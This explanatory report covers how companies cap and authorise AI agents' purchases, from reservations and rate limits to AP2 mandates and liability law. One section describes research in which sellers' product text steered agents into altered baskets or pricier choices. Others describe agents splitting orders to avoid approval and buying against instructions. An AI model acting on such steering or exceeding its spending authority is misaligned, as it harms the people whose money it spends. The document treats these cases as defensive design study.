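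Per-purchase limits don't add up in this way, but copying them makes purchase splitting easier. If each of the five agents orders four monitors at $360 each, every order costs $1,440, well under the manager's $5,000 limit. Together the agents have bought the twenty monitors for $7,200, a purchase that should have gone to the director for approval. No agent split anything, and each may have been filling what looked like a separate request. GSA SmartPay's rule for human cardholders counts all parts of a defined need as one purchase. To apply that rule to agents, the company has to add up orders by purpose as well as by agent.

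### Raising the limit on evidence

The manager's limit works best as a ceiling for her agent, with a lower limit based on the agent's task. The company can raise that lower limit as the agent proves itself, and the World Economic Forum calls the evidence required for an increase a promotion gate. Holmström describes three levels, in which an agent gives advice, acts under specified conditions, or completes routine work without prior approval, and stresses that an agent can move down as well as up.

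Both distinguish capability, which is what the agent can do, from authority, which is what the company has decided to let it do. Holmström draws on an experiment with management consultants in which GPT-4 improved their speed and quality on some tasks but made them less accurate on another. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably fail on different tasks, but an agent that finds cheap monitors reliably may still be poor at judging the cancellation terms of a software contract. Success with one shouldn't automatically bring authority over the other.

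The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence is enough. With a $40 review that catches half of bad purchases, as before, it justifies a limit of x when the share of bad purchases is no more than 40 / (0.5 × x). An agent with a share p of bad purchases makes n good ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is below p, the company needs a run long enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

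| Limit per purchase | Highest acceptable share of bad purchases | Good purchases needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 16% | 18 |
| $1,000 | 8% | 36 |
| $2,500 | 3.2% | 93 |
| $5,000 | 1.6% | 186 |
| $10,000 | 0.8% | 373 |

If one purchase in the record was bad, the agent would need about 295 in total to qualify for $5,000.

These numbers depend on errors being independent, which is an optimistic assumption for an agent. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the errors in any number of similar purchases average out no better than those in ten independent purchases.

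Purchases from more kinds of situation add much more evidence than extra purchases of the same kind. Suppose errors are correlated at 0.1 within one kind of situation, such as replacing broken equipment, but unrelated between different kinds. The company could then get as much evidence as 186 independent purchases would give from 360 purchases, ten from each of 36 kinds of situation. With a hundred purchases of each kind, it would still need 21 kinds, or 2,100 purchases.

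The record should also include purchases as large as the new limit would allow, since a long run of $50 orders is little evidence of how an agent would handle a $4,000 contract. The company can collect this evidence safely by letting the agent propose purchases above its current limit and having a person decide whether to approve them. An approval is useful evidence only if the person actually checked the purchase. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers may come to defer to the agent, and suggests testing them regularly on cases with known answers.

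The record should also include blocked attempts. If an agent tried to overspend eleven times and its card was declined each time, its completed purchases might still look perfect. SAP's software logs both blocked and permitted actions, so a company using it could count the blocked attempts.

A very good record justifies raising an agent's per-purchase limit but not removing its weekly cap, because a few hundred good purchases can't rule out a rare fault that makes every purchase bad. Stripe lets businesses remove spending controls for trusted agents with broad mandates, but a company would do better to raise the cap to the most it could afford to lose and keep it there.

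A record can also go out of date before it is complete. At the manager's pace of fifteen purchases a week, 186 purchases take more than twelve weeks. Holmström recommends reapproving an agent's authority after a change to its model, instructions, data or policies, and a developer may well release a new model within those twelve weeks. The company can replay the old requests with the new version instead of starting over. This takes hours instead of months, but it doesn't show how the new version would bargain with a real supplier. Until the new version passes, the agent can go back to a $500 limit.

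## Spending limits checked at the moment of payment

Suppose the manager's agent has now earned her full limit of $5,000 per purchase. If the company wrote that limit into the agent's instructions, the agent would probably keep to it most of the time. But an AI model processes its instructions together with everything else it reads, including suppliers' web pages. It can misread the limit, miscount what it has spent or conclude that an exception is justified.

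*Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents consume, calls a budget stated in the prompt soft enforcement, because it relies on the agent to cooperate. Under hard enforcement, a separate program adds up the agent's usage after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit. Stating the budget in the prompt is still useful, because an agent that knows it has $6,000 left can look for cheaper monitors instead of having its order refused at the checkout.

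A hard limit on purchases has to act before the money is spent. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested five existing ways of restraining agents on a task that kept retrying paid calls to an AI model. Some capped the number of steps, and others checked the cost after each call. All five overspent in each of 30 runs. Khan's own software, which checks before each call, never overspent. Neither did a four-line counter that used the same cost estimates, so the check can be simple for a single agent.

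The agent must also have no other way to pay. If the manager's agent has the number of an unrestricted company card in its files, it can skip the check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a design in which only one component, called the Airlock, may use the payment provider's credentials.

### Intent, authorisation and settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), divide a payment into three layers:

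- In the intent layer, AI turns a goal into a structured request. The manager's agent compares monitors and sellers here, and ends with a request to pay a particular supplier a particular amount.
- In the authorisation layer, software applies fixed rules to the request. It either accepts the request or rejects it, and the agent may revise a rejected one.
- In the settlement layer, a bank, card network or blockchain carries out the accepted payment without changing or reinterpreting it.

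Davidovic and Tourpe want to keep AI's flexible reasoning in the first layer because language models can respond differently to the same request. They argue that settings that make a model more predictable don't solve this, since identical requests still aren't guaranteed to get identical answers. Fraud-detection models can inform the authorisation layer but don't make the decision, and people still choose the rules. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and don't suggest that all payment systems already work this way.

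The separation ensures that software enforces a limit consistently, whether or not the limit is sensible. The same software will enforce a $500,000 limit as reliably as a $5,000 one. A company can also add an AI reviewer to judge whether a team needs the monitors. This doesn't weaken the limits as long as the reviewer can only refuse purchases. If the reviewer is wrong, the company may miss a useful purchase or make a bad one that the fixed rules allowed, but it can't exceed its budget.

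### One payment, step by step

Suppose the manager's agent wants ten monitors at $360 each. Tax and delivery will add something to the $3,600, so the agent asks to spend up to $4,000. Her monthly budget has $6,000 left. A careful system would handle the request like this:

1. It confirms which agent is asking and for which principal, and that nobody has withdrawn the agent's authority.
2. It checks that the company permits this supplier and this type of purchase. A card usually carries only the merchant's category, so a rule that allows electronics shops could also let the agent buy gift cards there.
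3. It compares $4,000 with the per-purchase limit of $5,000.
4. It adds $4,000 to everything already spent or reserved this month and compares the total with the aggregate limit of $100,000.
5. It makes a reservation, which sets the $4,000 aside so that no other purchase can use it.
6. It allows the payment, with $4,000 as the most the supplier may charge.
7. When the final charge arrives, it records the actual amount and releases the rest.

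If the final charge is $3,890, the budget changes as follows:

| Stage | Spent on the monitors | Reserved | Left for other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| After the reservation | $0 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| After the final charge | $3,890 | $0 | $2,110 |

Existing systems follow parts of this sequence. AWS offers a payment service for agents that validates a request and checks the budget before it signs the transaction. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for small payments between programs, which refuses any payment above $10 or any that would take the day's total above $100. In tests, these rules cut spending from $550 to $400. The tests involved no real bank, so the result mainly confirms that the software applied its own rules.

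The last step is difficult because the system can't always confirm whether a payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do and consume, releases a reservation if it can confirm that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the whole reservation as spent. For the monitors, that could leave $4,000 of the budget unusable until someone checks with the supplier, but releasing the money too early could let the agent spend it twice.

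According to Stripe, the final charge for a card payment usually arrives a day or two after the card is approved, and it can be higher than the approved amount. In one of Stripe's examples, a $75 approval is followed by a $92 charge. The company using the agent should therefore keep the reservation until the final charge arrives and leave a margin in the budget for any increase.

### Two purchases and one balance

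Checking the balance without reserving the money fails when two requests arrive together. Suppose the manager has two agents, her budget has $6,000 left, and each agent wants to spend $4,000:

| Moment | First agent | Second agent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $6,000 and passes the check | | $6,000 |
| 2 | | Reads $6,000 and passes the check | $6,000 |
| 3 | Pays $4,000 | | $2,000 |
| 4 | | Pays $4,000 | −$2,000 |

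The agents have spent $8,000, although each check was correct when the software made it. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which step happens first. The possible overspend grows with the number of agents. If k agents each spend x at the same moment and the budget has R left, they can overspend by k × x − R. Ten agents spending $5,000 each from a balance of $5,000 would overspend by $45,000.

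An atomic reservation prevents this by reading the balance and subtracting the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first agent's reservation leaves $2,000, so the software refuses the second agent's request for $4,000. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe the same weakness in payments made by people. They work for ChainIT, which has a payment product to sell. ChainIT's design reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential for the payment.

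*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that reservations keep total spending within a budget B under two conditions. For each payment i, let rᵢ be the amount reserved, uᵢ the most that the payment provider has instructions to pay, and aᵢ the amount it actually pays. The company's software must make the reservation first, so that uᵢ ≤ rᵢ, and it must refuse any new reservation that would take the total above B. The provider must honour its instructions, so that aᵢ ≤ uᵢ. Adding up all the payments then gives

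Σaᵢ ≤ Σuᵢ ≤ Σrᵢ ≤ B.

The company can verify its own software but must rely on the provider for the second condition. Stripe's $92 charge on a $75 approval would violate that condition.

Khan reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units for calls to an AI model. Each call cost 23 units. Without a lock (a mechanism that makes other requests wait), all three agents passed the check before any had recorded its cost, and they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation before each call, they never went over 60. Khan wrote the faulty code on purpose and removed nearly all the randomness, so the trials don't show how often this happens in practice. But 11 of the 110 entries in Khan's catalogue of budget problems in agent software follow the same pattern.

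Reservations can also block purchases that the company could afford. Each agent in Khan's locked version had to reserve 31 units for a call that cost 23, so only one of the three could go ahead, although the budget could cover two. This should matter less for monitors, whose price the agent knows before it pays, than for calls to AI models, whose price depends on how much text the model produces.

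Another way to avoid the race is to divide the money before the agents start. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands work to another must give up part of its allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over −$1,000 and gain $1,000. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out. The next release fixed both faults, but they are a good reason to test the limits before trusting an agent with money.

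Some systems let one agent set a spending limit for another but don't track spending against it. Under *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity standard for agents, one agent can authorise another to spend up to 50 cents on a task, but the authorisation doesn't record how much the second agent has already spent, so other software has to keep the running total. A company that assumed the authorisation did this would have no limit on total spending.

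### Retries and duplicate orders

An atomic reservation, which checks the budget and sets the money aside in a single step, doesn't prevent an agent from buying the same thing twice. Suppose the agent orders ten monitors for $2,500, receives no confirmation and sends the order again. The budget had $6,000 left, so the software approves both orders, and the supplier delivers twenty monitors.

The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, a unique reference that stays the same whenever a program retries a request. In APEX, a second payment request with the same key returns the result of the first without charging again. APEX rejects a request with a different key if it is for something already paid for.

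This only works if the retry reuses the original key. AWS's payment requests include a similar token, but a sample command in its documentation generates a new random one each time it runs, so software that repeated the command could lose the protection. Taking the key from something outside the agent, such as the requisition number, is safer because an agent that restarts may no longer have the key it chose before.

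*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to AI computing budgets. It ties each allowance to the underlying task, so an agent can't get a second allowance by restarting, retrying or changing its name. A company could likewise let each requisition pay for only one order. If a supplier's website doesn't accept idempotency keys, the agent's software should look for an existing order before it tries again.

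Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue, with 27 of the 110 entries. The biggest reported loss among its confirmed incidents was about $2,150, which is less than an agent would lose by repeating a $2,500 order once. The losses were bills for using AI models, not for goods. Khan chose projects where people had reported such problems, so the catalogue can't show how common they are.

### Limiting how fast an agent can spend

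A rate limit slows down a faulty agent even when each of its purchases is within the other limits. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) explains a common method, the token bucket, for requests to computer systems. The same method can limit spending if each token represents one dollar. The bucket holds at most b dollars and refills at a rate of ρ dollars an hour. The software refuses a purchase of x dollars if the bucket contains less than x, and otherwise removes x from the bucket.

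If the bucket contained L dollars after the last purchase, and h hours have passed since then, it now contains

min(b, L + ρ × h).

The agent can start with at most b, and the refill adds at most ρt in t hours, so its spending in that time can't exceed

b + ρt.

With b = $5,000 and ρ = $10,000 an hour, the exposure over half an hour is $5,000 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $10,000. The same agent without a rate limit could spend $900,000:

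| Time before someone stops the agent | Most it can spend with the token bucket | At $5,000 every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $5,167 | $30,000 |
| 30 minutes | $10,000 | $900,000 |
| 8 hours | $85,000 | $14.4 million |

The capacity b has to be at least as large as the biggest purchase the agent may make, or the software would never allow that purchase. The refill rate ρ can be much lower. The manager's budget of $100,000 a month comes to about $625 per working hour, so a refill of $10,000 an hour is sixteen times what she normally needs. At $1,000 an hour, the half-hour exposure would be only $5,500, but the agent would have to wait five hours between two $5,000 purchases. A company could let her approve an exception on the rare day when her team needs both sooner.

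The bucket doesn't replace a weekly cap. At $10,000 an hour, a faulty agent would still reach $75,000 in seven hours. That gives people most of a working day to notice, compared with two and a half minutes without a rate limit.

When a limit resets at a fixed time, an agent can spend twice the limit within minutes. Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, daily limits reset at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in California. An agent with a $5,000 daily limit could spend $5,000 just before then and another $5,000 just after. With the token bucket above, those two purchases would have to be half an hour apart.

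### Small purchases that add up

An agent can follow every rule about single purchases and still buy something the company would have refused. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems of agents that pay each other. At the manager's company, one agent might renew the same $900 subscription every day. It might split an order for twenty monitors into four orders of five, at $1,800 each. Or four agents might each place one of those orders, so that even a check of each agent's own history would find nothing odd.

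An agent can get around a spending limit without intending to. If the software refuses a $7,200 order, an agent told to buy twenty monitors may try a smaller quantity and, when that works, order again.

To prevent this, the software has to add up spending across purchases and agents and compare the total with the approval threshold. If the company has already spent S on the same purpose in the past thirty days, a new purchase of x needs approval when S + x > $5,000. The first two orders of five monitors bring the total to $3,600. The third would take it to $5,400, so it goes to the director.

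Each way of adding up purchases covers a different gap:

| Total kept for | What it can catch | How a purchase can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier | Repeated or divided orders from one seller | The agents buy from several sellers |
| Each purpose | Parts of one need, whoever buys them and wherever | Someone gives the purchases different purposes |
| Each principal | Everything bought by all the manager's agents | Agents working for different managers buy for the same project |

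The company needs all three totals, because an order left out of one will often be counted in another. The purpose should come from a requisition that a person wrote or approved. If the agent states the purpose itself, it might call one order "replacement screens" and the next "meeting room equipment", and the software would count them separately.

Totals also produce false alarms. A team that buys $300 of train tickets every working day passes $5,000 with the same seller on the seventeenth day. The director could raise the threshold for the train company only.

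### Cards, purchasing software and wallets

A company can enforce these limits through a payment card, through the software that handles its purchase orders, or through a programmable wallet, which holds digital money and applies rules before paying it out. They act at different points and have different information:

| | When the check happens | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
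| Company card | When the merchant asks for payment | Merchant, category, country and amount | Totals may be late and charges may rise |
| Purchasing software | Before the order | Items, supplier, purpose and budget | An agent with another way to pay can avoid it |
| Programmable wallet | When the wallet pays | Recipient, currency and amount | Payments are hard to reverse |

Stripe's limits can apply to one card or to all of a cardholder's cards. Spending on an old card counts toward its replacement's limit, so an agent can't reset the limit by getting a new number. If the company sets no limits, Stripe applies a $500 daily limit. But Stripe adds up spending only on a "best-effort" basis, and the total may be up to 30 seconds late. An agent that spends $5,000 every ten seconds could spend another $15,000 in that time.

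The company can close most of that gap by having its own software approve each charge, because the software can make an atomic reservation first. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before Stripe falls back on the card's own rules. Those rules should therefore be strict. If the company leaves them loose because its software is stricter, an outage would leave only the loose rules in force.

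Purchasing software is the best place to add up spending by purpose, because it has the original purchase request. Ramp gives agents tools for purchase requests, approvals and purchase orders, as well as budgets. If an agent bought twenty monitors in four payments to electronics shops, a card company would see no link between the payments, whereas purchasing software could match all four to one request. The software can do this only for orders that pass through it, so the company using the agent has to make sure the agent's card won't work without an approved order.

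Wallets enforce their limits most directly. With Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet signs a permission that lets an agent spend up to a set amount of one currency in each period. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, enforces the limit. According to the documentation for Base, one of the blockchains that run the contract, the contract records total spending in the current period. Blockchains like this process transactions in order, so two payments shouldn't be able to use the same part of the allowance. However, the contract can't check whether a payment is for monitors, and the owner usually can't dispute a payment afterwards.

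Some services set a spending limit for each task. In an example from AWS's *Create a payment session*, an agent may spend $100 within 60 minutes, after which the service rejects further payments. The service doesn't deduct a payment from the budget if it fails at the signing stage. The budget is optional, and each new session can have its own, so the company has to control who may open sessions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes the service as a preview intended for very small payments, often under a dollar.

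Companies can also put one limit inside another. Bridge, which supports cards backed by digital-currency wallets, recommends a high limit on the blockchain and tighter card limits, which are easier to change. But if someone configures the card wrongly, the company can lose everything up to the high limit, so even that limit should be an amount it can afford to lose.

None of the products covers payments made through the others, and even Ramp's card controls may not cover its wallet for agents. A company that uses all three routes needs one ledger that reserves money for every payment. If its products can't share a ledger, it can divide the $100,000 budget among them.

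### What a spending limit can't catch

Ten monitors for $3,600 pass every check above, even if the team already has ten in a cupboard. A $900 printer also passes if the agent pays $1,260 for it. The software could catch the overpriced printer by comparing the price with what the company last paid, but it would have no earlier price for a consulting contract or anything else the company has never bought.

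A payment can also be much smaller than the commitment behind it. Suppose the agent signs a three-year contract for software at $400 a month. The card company checks a payment of $400, but the manager's company now owes $14,400, nearly three times the agent's limit. Purchasing software could apply the limit to the whole contract if someone enters its full value. If the agent enters that value, the check depends on the agent having read the cancellation terms correctly.

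## Proof of authority, and who pays for an unauthorised purchase

When the manager's agent orders twenty monitors, the supplier sees a customer account, a delivery address and a card number. It doesn't know whether she asked for the monitors, or whether the agent may spend $7,200 without the finance director's approval.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes how a much smaller purchase can go wrong. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The user may have linked the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and the checkout still accepts that general permission.

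### From an instruction to a signed payment

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to try to supply the missing connection. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, and a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

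AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also defines a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment, and a trusted surface, a screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. The trusted surface may not use a language model. If the manager wants ten monitors for at most $4,000 and then leaves for a meeting, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate, which lists the acceptable models, the quantity and the permitted sellers. It also drafts an open Payment Mandate with the maximum amount, the permitted payees and the card.
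2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The signed mandates identify the agent's own signing key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed versions of both mandates and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's record, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
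5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures and conditions, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the supplier. The supplier compares them with the basket it signed, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

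If the manager stays at her desk, she approves the closed mandates herself and the agent doesn't need open ones.

In the second step, either the manager signs with her own key or the company that provides the agent signs for her. Having the company sign is simpler, but everyone who relies on the signature then has to trust that the company asked her.

No single party checks everything:

| Party | What it receives | What it can check |
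|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Checkout Mandates and a payment token | Items, quantities and permitted sellers |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Payment Mandates | Amount, budget, card and payee |
| Supplier's payment processor | Payment token, which may contain the Payment Mandates | Whether the payment belongs to this basket |

The supplier therefore doesn't normally learn that the manager would have paid $4,000. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives privacy as the reason for separating the mandates, but the separation also helps the buyer bargain, because a supplier that knew the maximum could charge it.

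A company can add its own conditions, such as a valid requisition number. But any party that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so the company would first have to get its suppliers to support it. A supplier that can't confirm a condition may also ask for the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

AP2 gives weaker protection against repeated use of one mandate. Agents are not supposed to approve a second purchase under the same open mandate unless the first has failed, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping purchases. The manager's company should still reserve the money in its own software before each payment.

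The protocol is also new. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) could not find a complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*.

### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

The card networks started by identifying the agent. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Suite register agents and use signatures and network tokens to distinguish them from malicious bots, according to Davidovic and Tourpe. A registered agent can still buy the wrong thing, so the supplier needs to know more than the agent's identity.

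Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google to let users authorise and control what agents do for them. This scheme is closer to AP2 and compatible with it.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol mainly standardises the checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) lists its operations as creating, retrieving, updating, completing and cancelling a checkout session. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that sellers keep their own back-end systems and payment processing. Stripe's tokens let an agent use a payment method the user has approved without exposing the card details to it.

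| Scheme | Main job | What it can show a seller |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Records the user's conditions and approval | The basket meets the conditions for goods |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce, Mastercard Agent Suite | Register and identify agents | A recognised agent is asking |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Records what the user authorised | The user approved this kind of action |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Standardises the checkout | The order is complete and has a means of payment |

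These schemes overlap and may partly merge. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets sign-in standards, announced that it would develop payment standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group doing the work.

Commercial use has been less steady than the announcements suggest. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a June 2026 discussion, reports that OpenAI withdrew its instant checkout pilot. It also reports a large fall in transactions on x402, the protocol used by one of Ramp's payment methods for agents. A company choosing a scheme now could easily pick one that few of its suppliers will ever support.

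### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A valid signature shows which key signed a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the document describes what the user wanted. If the manager's agent writes "twenty monitors" instead of "ten monitors" in the mandate and she approves it without reading carefully, every later check will pass. Luitel suggests keeping her original words with the structured version so that an investigator can compare them.

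The seller's offer may also be too vague to judge. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to book a three-night stay within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave a nightly rate and said the rate included a mandatory charge, but it didn't mention tax. The agent couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget, and the only record of what the page had shown was the agent's own. AP2 avoids part of this problem by having the seller sign the final basket, but the signature doesn't preserve the advertising that led the agent there.

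A signed order also doesn't guarantee that the buyer receives what was ordered. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* points out that neither AP2 nor the Agentic Commerce Protocol specifies whether the delivered product matches its description. Some digital purchases are harder to inspect than a shipment of monitors and can do more damage.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The order, price, mandate and delivery receipt are all valid, but the computer comes with an administrator's login. A refund would return the $20 but might not cancel the login. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining such purchases until software has checked what they allow the agent to do. Their prototype accepted all 20 safe test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe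 ones. They wrote these tests themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well the prototype would handle real cloud services.

### Steered choices with valid signatures

Sellers can exploit the fact that a signature covers a purchase but not the decision behind it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested this on AP2's own sample software, using product descriptions to influence the agent as a dishonest seller could.

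In one test, the text caused the agent to assemble a basket that differed from the listing, for instance with a changed price or an extra item, in 56% of trials. The basket still had valid signatures. In another test, a factual claim about the products led the agent to recommend a more expensive one in 73% of trials. This basket matched the listing exactly, so a signature check would find nothing wrong.

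The second kind of steering is harder to remove by training because the text contains no instruction for a model to ignore, and the agent reasons correctly from a false premise. It worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. Of the two small models behind the main results, the newer was misled more often than the older (73% against 23%). One model from another company was misled only 1.2% of the time, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

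The high rates come from small, cheap models and from the last of several rounds in which the researchers improved the wording of the attacks, so they don't measure the share of ordinary purchases at risk. In the version they tested, the user also sees the final basket and could refuse it. But she would have to know that a cheaper product was available, and finding that out was the agent's job.

Their proposed remedy, A-VIP, records each listing as the agent saw it. Before payment, it checks that the products, prices, quantities and payee in the basket match that record and the user's request. This catches altered baskets without judging the seller's language, and it rejected no legitimate purchases in their tests.

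A-VIP can't block a steered choice, because the basket is consistent. Instead, it prompts the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products, unless the user has set a budget. So if the manager sets a $4,000 maximum for ten $360 monitors, a seller could steer the agent towards monitors that cost $40 more each. She could set the maximum closer to the expected price, but delivery charges might then block a good purchase.

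### Whether the company has to honour the order

A company can owe money for an order that broke the company's own rules. Under the law of agency in the US and other common-law countries, a person acting for a company can commit it mainly through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the company has told the person to do, expressly or by implication. Apparent authority arises when the company's own conduct leads a seller to reasonably believe that the person may make the purchase.

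Suppose the company has paid the manager's orders from one supplier for years. If it privately cuts her limit to $1,000 and she orders a $3,000 printer the next day, the supplier can usually hold the company to the contract, because the company's own conduct made her appear to have authority. Her assurance alone wouldn't be enough. The US government is an exception, so its suppliers have to check an official's actual authority.

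US law mostly treats software as a tool, without deciding whether it can be an agent in this legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. Its official comments describe such software as a tool of the person who uses it, but also recognise that software might one day act autonomously and allow courts to take that into account. A federal law from 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

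If the manager's agent is a tool, its order is the company's own order, much as if she had filled in the supplier's web form. If a court instead compared the agent to an employee, the company would probably still have to pay, because it gave the agent a login and a card. The two approaches differ more when someone manipulates the agent or the agent behaves very strangely.

UETA's rule on mistakes doesn't help the company much. It lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error with another party's software, if that software gave no chance to correct it. It isn't aimed at a company whose own software made the error. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the seller knew, or had reason to know, about the error.

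Singapore's highest court considered a mistake of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the deals the next day, and the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the trader had known of the mistake, the judges looked at what the trader's programmer knew and intended. They could do this because the program followed fixed rules. No programmer chooses the price that a language model negotiates, so another court might have to look at what the company expected or what its staff noticed.

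The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An order for 20,000 monitors from a six-person team might meet both conditions, but an order for twenty almost certainly wouldn't. The Model Law is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it.

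### The instruction gap

Contract law determines whether the company owes the supplier, while payment law separately determines whether the bank was entitled to take the money from the company's account. Most payment systems require a payment to trace back to an authorised instruction from the account holder or someone legally acting for them.

Davidovic and Tourpe use the term "instruction gap" for the mismatch between this requirement and a broad mandate. Suppose the manager tells her agent to keep the team supplied for up to $10,000 a month. On the 14th, it pays $3,890 to a supplier she has never heard of. She authorised the agent to spend but never gave an instruction for that payment. Davidovic and Tourpe expect this gap to leave account holders with unexpected payments and payment companies with disputes. They argue for a broader legal idea of authorisation, based on verifiable mandates,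 clear limits and records.

The gap is probably smaller than it appears, because people already authorise a series of payments when they set up a subscription or direct debit, and EU and UK law expressly allows this. But someone who sets up a direct debit knows who will collect the money, whereas an agent may choose the payee later. European rules also generally require customers to authenticate an online payment with a code tied to its amount and payee, unless an exemption applies. Customers can't easily do this before the agent has found a seller.

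AP2 links each closed mandate to conditions that the user approved, which helps show that the user authorised the purchase. It is still uncertain whether a court would accept a mandate signed by the agent as the account holder's instruction.

Existing US rules often leave the loss with a company that gave its agent the means to pay:

- Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, and this generally applies to business cards too. But use isn't unauthorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority. A card issuer can also agree different terms with a company that has at least ten employee cards.
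- For business bank transfers, a company may have to bear the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. This can happen if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed. The company can escape by proving that whoever sent the order didn't get access through its staff or from a source it controlled. It could hardly prove that about an agent using a login the company had issued.

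Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable said that a major obstacle was the lack of a legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. That seems right for payments, but it would be too strong for contracts, where UETA already covers a good deal. Several participants thought that agents raised an old legal problem in a new form. They also expected contracts to allocate most losses between businesses, without detailed regulation.

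### Twenty monitors and a hidden limit

Suppose the company's written policy limits the agent to $5,000 per purchase, but someone set the agent's card limit to $10,000. The agent orders twenty monitors for $7,200 through the company's usual account. The supplier knows nothing about the policy and delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

Under US law, the company very probably has to pay the full $7,200. The supplier had no reason to suspect a spending limit, because it received a normal order from an existing customer, with a working card, for something offices often buy. A court would probably not reduce the price to $5,000, because the supplier agreed to sell twenty monitors as one order.

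The company's chances of recovering money depend on whom it asks:

| From whom | What the company can probably recover |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Whatever the returns policy or the supplier's goodwill allows |
| Card issuer | Nothing for unauthorised use, because the company gave the agent the card |
| Software provider | Nothing if the company set the wrong limit; possibly its losses if the software failed to apply the right one |
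| Manager | Usually little or nothing, though the company may discipline her |

If the supplier takes the monitors back for a 15% restocking fee, the company loses $1,080. That loss would be the starting point for a claim against a software provider that had promised to enforce the $5,000 limit, although software contracts often cap the amount a customer can recover.

The answer changes if the supplier had received a mandate for only ten monitors. Under AP2, it should have rejected the order for twenty. If it accepted the order anyway, it could hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to buy them. The company would have a good case for returning the monitors and recovering the full $7,200. It would have to act quickly, because a company that uses goods after learning that their purchase was unauthorised has usually accepted the purchase.

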